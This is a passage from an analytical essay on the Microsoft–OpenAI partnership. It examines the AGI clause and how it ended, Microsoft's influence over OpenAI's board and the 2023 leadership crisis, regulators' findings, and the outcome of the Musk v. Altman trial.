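The best argument for the clause is that it left the decision to directors who had no legal duty to serve Microsoft's interests. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises a term sheet for the capped-profit company that Altman sent Musk in August 2018. In it, OpenAI warned investors that the directors' fiduciary duties, their legal obligations of loyalty and care, "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners". The directors of an ordinary company would struggle to justify withholding its most valuable product from its largest investor, but OpenAI's directors could have cited the nonprofit's purpose.

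OpenAI's leaders do seem to have had this in mind. In October 2022 Altman texted Musk that OpenAI had needed a great deal of capital but also a way to "give the AGI to humanity", and that he had seen no alternative to the capped-profit structure. Altman was defending himself, since Musk had just accused him of a "bait and switch". But OpenAI had expressed the same thinking in its 2018 term sheet, before Microsoft had invested anything, when it told investors that it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI.

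The clause was narrower than this purpose, however. It kept AGI from Microsoft but did not require OpenAI to use AGI in any particular way. OpenAI could have sold access at whatever price customers would pay, or licensed the system to Amazon. Only the charter and the nonprofit's legal duties restricted such deals.

The definition was also too vague to settle a dispute. To decide whether a system outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", someone has to choose which work counts and whether to measure it by jobs, hours or wages. A model that could do nearly all office work but could not nurse a patient or repair a roof might pass or fail depending on those choices. By 2025, neither chief executive had much respect for the concept. The Decoder quotes Altman calling AGI "not a super useful term" and Nadella dismissing any claim to have reached it as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".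 Nadella had an interest in belittling a milestone that could deprive Microsoft of its licence. Altman's remark is more telling, because OpenAI needed the term to have a usable meaning in order to exclude Microsoft.

The profit test made the definition of AGI more concrete but served the mission less well. The charter defines AGI by what a system can do, whereas profit also depends on competition and costs. Under the test, OpenAI might have built a system that outperformed people at most work and still have had to license it to Microsoft because rivals had driven prices down. A system too dangerous to sell might also have failed the test because it would not have earned enough profit, and the safeguard would then have been missing in a case where it mattered most to the mission.

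The board's independence was also doubtful. Musk alleged in his complaint that in November 2023 Microsoft had paid only a fraction of its $10 billion commitment and could cripple OpenAI by withholding its cloud, and he concluded that the board would never declare AGI. As the plaintiff, he was not a neutral source, but his claim about the cloud follows from the exclusivity agreement, because OpenAI had no other supplier.

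By 2025 people had the opposite worry, that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, described the clause as a protection against commercial exploitation or abuse of new AI capabilities, but also pointed out that the board could declare AGI to get out of the contract or bargain for a better one. Both worries were reasonable, because OpenAI had a motive to delay a declaration while it depended on Microsoft and a motive to hurry one once it had other sources of money and computing. Neither motive has anything to do with whether a model is AGI. This seems a more serious flaw than the vague definition, since a better definition would not have removed it.

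### How the clause ended

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to convert its capped-profit company into a more conventional business and needed Microsoft's cooperation. Microsoft used the talks to try to renegotiate the clause. According to Jin, it hoped either to delete the clause or to secure exclusive access to OpenAI's technology even after a declaration of AGI.

Microsoft got most of this in October 2025. OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive rights and the companies' revenue sharing would also last only until AGI.

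The new terms nearly reversed the clause, which since 2019 had kept only AGI from Microsoft. Microsoft would now have access to AGI, and a verified declaration that OpenAI had reached it would end only Microsoft's exclusivity, its share of revenue and its access to OpenAI's research methods. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, judged that Microsoft appeared to have won substantial concessions, and on AGI that is clearly right.

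The panel addressed one objection to the old arrangement, that OpenAI was the sole judge of a question in which it had a financial interest. But The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* found that neither company had disclosed how they would pick the experts, and OpenAI declined to provide details. A panel would also have had to apply the same vague definition. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged.

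Two months later, the companies stopped tying the commercial terms to AGI. The agreement that Microsoft announced on 27 April 2026 ended its exclusivity and made OpenAI's revenue-share payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, as did Field (2026) in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*.

The phrase refers only to payments, but the conclusion holds for the main commercial terms. Microsoft no longer had any exclusivity that a declaration of AGI could end, and its licence and its income from OpenAI now ran to fixed dates. It is less clear from the terms Willison quotes whether verified AGI could still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods before 2030. The contract's definition of AGI became public weeks later in the Musk trial, by which time OpenAI could no longer use it to keep a model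 from Microsoft.

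## Who controlled OpenAI: the public account and the records

The AGI clause could protect the nonprofit's mission only if the nonprofit's board was free to act against Microsoft. Both companies told the public that the board had this freedom. In its 2019 announcements, OpenAI presented Microsoft as an investor and commercial partner in a company that the nonprofit's board controlled. In early 2023 it repeated that its nonprofit parent would continue to govern it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal* (2025). On its web page about its structure, OpenAI described itself as an independent company with no board seat for Microsoft, and Nadella said publicly that Microsoft did not want one.

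Under its 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft could appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. It chose not to for three and a half years, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) disclosed this in a footnote to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

Microsoft and OpenAI also shared a director, Reid Hoffman, for more than three years, until March 2023, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) notes. He had joined OpenAI's board as an early investor in his own right, not as Microsoft's representative, but he owed loyalty to both organisations while they negotiated with each other.

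### The right to block

Microsoft's most important power was its ability to block what the agreements called Major Decisions. According to an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court exhibits, these included changes to the capped-profit company's structure, payments to its partners, and any merger or dissolution. Each decision needed approval from a majority of the limited partners (the company's outside investors), with votes weighted by the money each had contributed. Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total, so the other limited partners, who by implication had contributed about $176 million, could not form a majority without it.

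Microsoft could stop the board from merging the company with another, but it could not make the board propose a merger, release a model or replace the chief executive.

Microsoft's Michael Wetter testified that the company had "zero voting rights" and "no role, to be super clear", and that OpenAI could not convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation without Microsoft's approval. Both statements are true if the first refers to the nonprofit's board, where Microsoft had no vote. The first would be wrong about the capped-profit company, because the CMA found that its investors could vote on a limited set of matters.

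The CMA described these rights as typical protections for a financial investor, but in practice their value depended on how much OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent. That need was acute in 2025, because a financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing its conversion by the end of the year. In October 2024, OpenAI had complained to the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to increase its influence. The CMA replied that the right in question was an investor protection, but that the way Microsoft may have used it was "consistent with a high degree of influence". In September 2025 the companies provisionally agreed on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which SoftBank's investment later diluted to 27%.

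### "Effectively owning"

Microsoft's executives knew early on that outsiders doubted OpenAI's independence. In September 2020, Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* quotes notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives the following month, which mention not wanting "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning". The last phrase has no object, but the judge wrote that it was "presumably" OpenAI. Nadella commented that Microsoft needed to think through Musk's view of "closed openai".

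GeekWire interprets the executives' remarks as being about a perception that Microsoft owned OpenAI. The quoted words sound more like a description of the facts, but they are fragments of someone's notes and therefore weak evidence. They do show that the question had come up at Microsoft three years before the board crisis.

In February 2022, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove the "Nonprofit from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". US law forbids a charity to operate for the benefit of private parties, which posed a risk for a charity that controlled an increasingly commercial company. Altman evidently regarded the nonprofit's control as real, since he wanted to end it. But less than a year later, OpenAI assured the public that the nonprofit would continue to govern.

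The nonprofit's directors also had few means of finding out what the company was doing. After creating the capped-profit company, OpenAI moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property into it. At trial, Nadella said he knew of no full-time employee of the nonprofit before March 2026, according to GeekWire. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Altman said in his defence that ChatGPT was a "research preview" built on existing technology, and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

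In January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when ChatGPT would offer a paid subscription. Altman asked whether he had "any preference on when we do it", and Nadella answered that sooner was best. OpenAI began charging on 1 February. It was not improper for Altman to consult a major investor, which also supplied the servers, about the timing of a commercial product. But two months earlier he had released ChatGPT without telling two of the directors who were supposed to oversee him.

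### November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Toner, McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. They also removed Greg Brockman from the board. The evening before, they had told Mira Murati, by then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. She phoned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was dismissed.

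So far, events matched the public account. The board had dismissed the chief executive without consulting Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and the CMA later found that the board's reasons were unrelated to Microsoft.

By Saturday evening, Brad Smith had the papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could hire Altman and his colleagues as soon as the state registry opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team, and matching their pay and the equity they had yet to receive, would cost about $25 billion. On Sunday night, after the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, Nadella announced that Altman was joining Microsoft.

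On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. On Tuesday morning Scott publicly offered a job to any of them who wanted one. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board.

Nadella testified that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that he was afraid they would go to a competitor. The FTC staff quote an interview published that Tuesday in which he sounded less worried. He said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights to carry on alone: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data."

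The CMA studied internal documents from both companies and called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". It noted that OpenAI's own staff and executives had organised the petition, but also concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. The staff's pressure is hard to separate from Microsoft's, because their threat to resign was more credible with Microsoft ready to hire them. Employees who resigned would have given up equity worth a great deal, which Microsoft was preparing to replace.

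### Choosing the new directors

While Altman negotiated his return on 21 November, he discussed possible directors by text with Nadella, Scott and Smith. The names were blacked out until Nadella testified in May 2026, when GeekWire published them. Scott responded "Strong strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist, but dropped the suggestion after Nadella mentioned Gordon's connections to Amazon. Nadella admitted in court that he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

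That is a normal concern for an investor but an odd qualification for a charity's board. Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's own candidates had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed to be mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". One of his candidates, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, later joined the board.

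Nadella said in his defence that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored those views. His defence is supported by the appointment of Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, who became a director even though Smith called him "so mercurial" and thought the choice too risky. The CMA also found that Altman had passed on Microsoft's views and that Microsoft's role in the selection was not decisive. GeekWire's description of the texts as "closer to a shadow veto" is therefore too strong, at least for Summers. Nobody has shown that the old board wanted Greene or Gordon and gave them up because of Microsoft.

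But the old directors could not disregard Microsoft in practice. They were bargaining with Altman, who had a job offer from Microsoft, and most of their staff were ready to leave with him. Altman also wanted Microsoft's agreement. In text messages that became public more than two years later, he told its executives that he would accept a board of Summers, D'Angelo and the technology executive Bret Taylor, and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers's phone number. Nadella then said publicly that Microsoft was "encouraged by the changes to the OpenAI board".

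### The observer seat

On 29 November Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals*, relayed reports that neither Microsoft nor other investors would have a seat on the new board. Late that day OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Board Gives Microsoft ‘Non-Voting Observer’ Status*. An observer can follow the board's discussions. The CMA dates Microsoft's right to an observer from December.

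Microsoft had pushed for an observer seat on OpenAI's board after Altman's dismissal, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). Microsoft clearly wanted to know what the board was doing. Nadella's statement that he did not want a board seat is compatible with this push only because an observer is not a director.

Microsoft gave up its board observer role on 9 July 2024, in a letter that cited the new board's progress. Redmond Channel Partner's *Antitrust Worries Pull Microsoft from OpenAI's Board* (2024) suggests that Microsoft wanted to reassure competition regulators, which is plausible because the CMA and the FTC were both examining the partnership. Microsoft probably lost little by leaving. FTC staff cite a company spokesperson who said Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, which planned regular meetings with its stakeholders.

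### What the regulators concluded

The CMA had begun looking into the partnership on 8 December 2023 because of Microsoft's part in Altman's return. British merger law distinguishes several degrees of power over another company. Material influence is the ability to affect its policy, for example by vetoing proposals. De facto control is the ability to decide that policy without a majority of the votes.

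Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. This went further than its public statements, but it also helped Microsoft, because the CMA had run out of time to review influence acquired in 2019 and could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024, when OpenAI wanted looser terms, it complained about Microsoft's position in five "critical inputs", which the CMA has redacted.

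On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. The evidence of influence included a partnership that OpenAI proposed in early 2023 with a company whose software competed with Microsoft's. OpenAI raised the idea with Microsoft, and the partnership did not go ahead, though the published text does not establish that Microsoft stopped it. The evidence against control included OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT Enterprise, a product aimed at Microsoft's own business customers, and its success in finding new investors.

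Critics said the government had pressed the CMA to go easy on large technology companies. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that the decision came one day after the formal inquiry opened, though the CMA had by then been collecting evidence for 15 months. The ruling's narrow scope is a stronger reason for caution. The CMA ruled only on whether Microsoft "currently" controlled OpenAI, and it relied heavily on the loosening of cloud exclusivity in January 2025. It did not decide whether Microsoft had control in 2023, when OpenAI could buy computing from no one else.

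The FTC staff report of January 2025 is less informative about Microsoft. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with the AI company Anthropic, and withholds most details that would identify the companies. The staff found that cloud companies had gained rights of consultation, control and exclusivity "to varying degrees", and that at least one received advance notice of important decisions. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

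### Musk v. Altman

In his lawsuit of August 2024, Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust by accepting his donations for a charitable purpose and then abandoning that purpose. He accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. To win against Microsoft, he had to prove that it knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help.

In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed two other claims against Microsoft but sent this one to trial. Her order lists the evidence that Microsoft knew: Scott's 2018 email asking whether OpenAI's donors were aware of its commercial plans, the "effectively owning" notes, and the 2022 proposal to remove the nonprofit from control. Microsoft answered that nobody had told it of any duties to Musk, and that OpenAI had assured it in each contract that the deal broke no obligation to anyone else. At that stage a judge must read the evidence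 in the plaintiff's favour, so she decided only that a jury could reasonably side with Musk.

The jury did not decide the question because it found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors returned their verdict on 18 May 2026 after two hours of deliberation, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was advisory, so the judge did not have to follow it, but she accepted it the same day. Almost four years before he sued, Musk had tweeted that OpenAI was captured by Microsoft, which cannot have helped his case. Nadella told Microsoft's lawyer that Musk had never contacted him to object to the deals of 2019, 2020 or 2023.

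The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder. They did not decide whether Microsoft had helped to breach a charitable trust. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thought such a finding could rarely be appealed because the rule on time limits is usually clear. By 26 May Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026).
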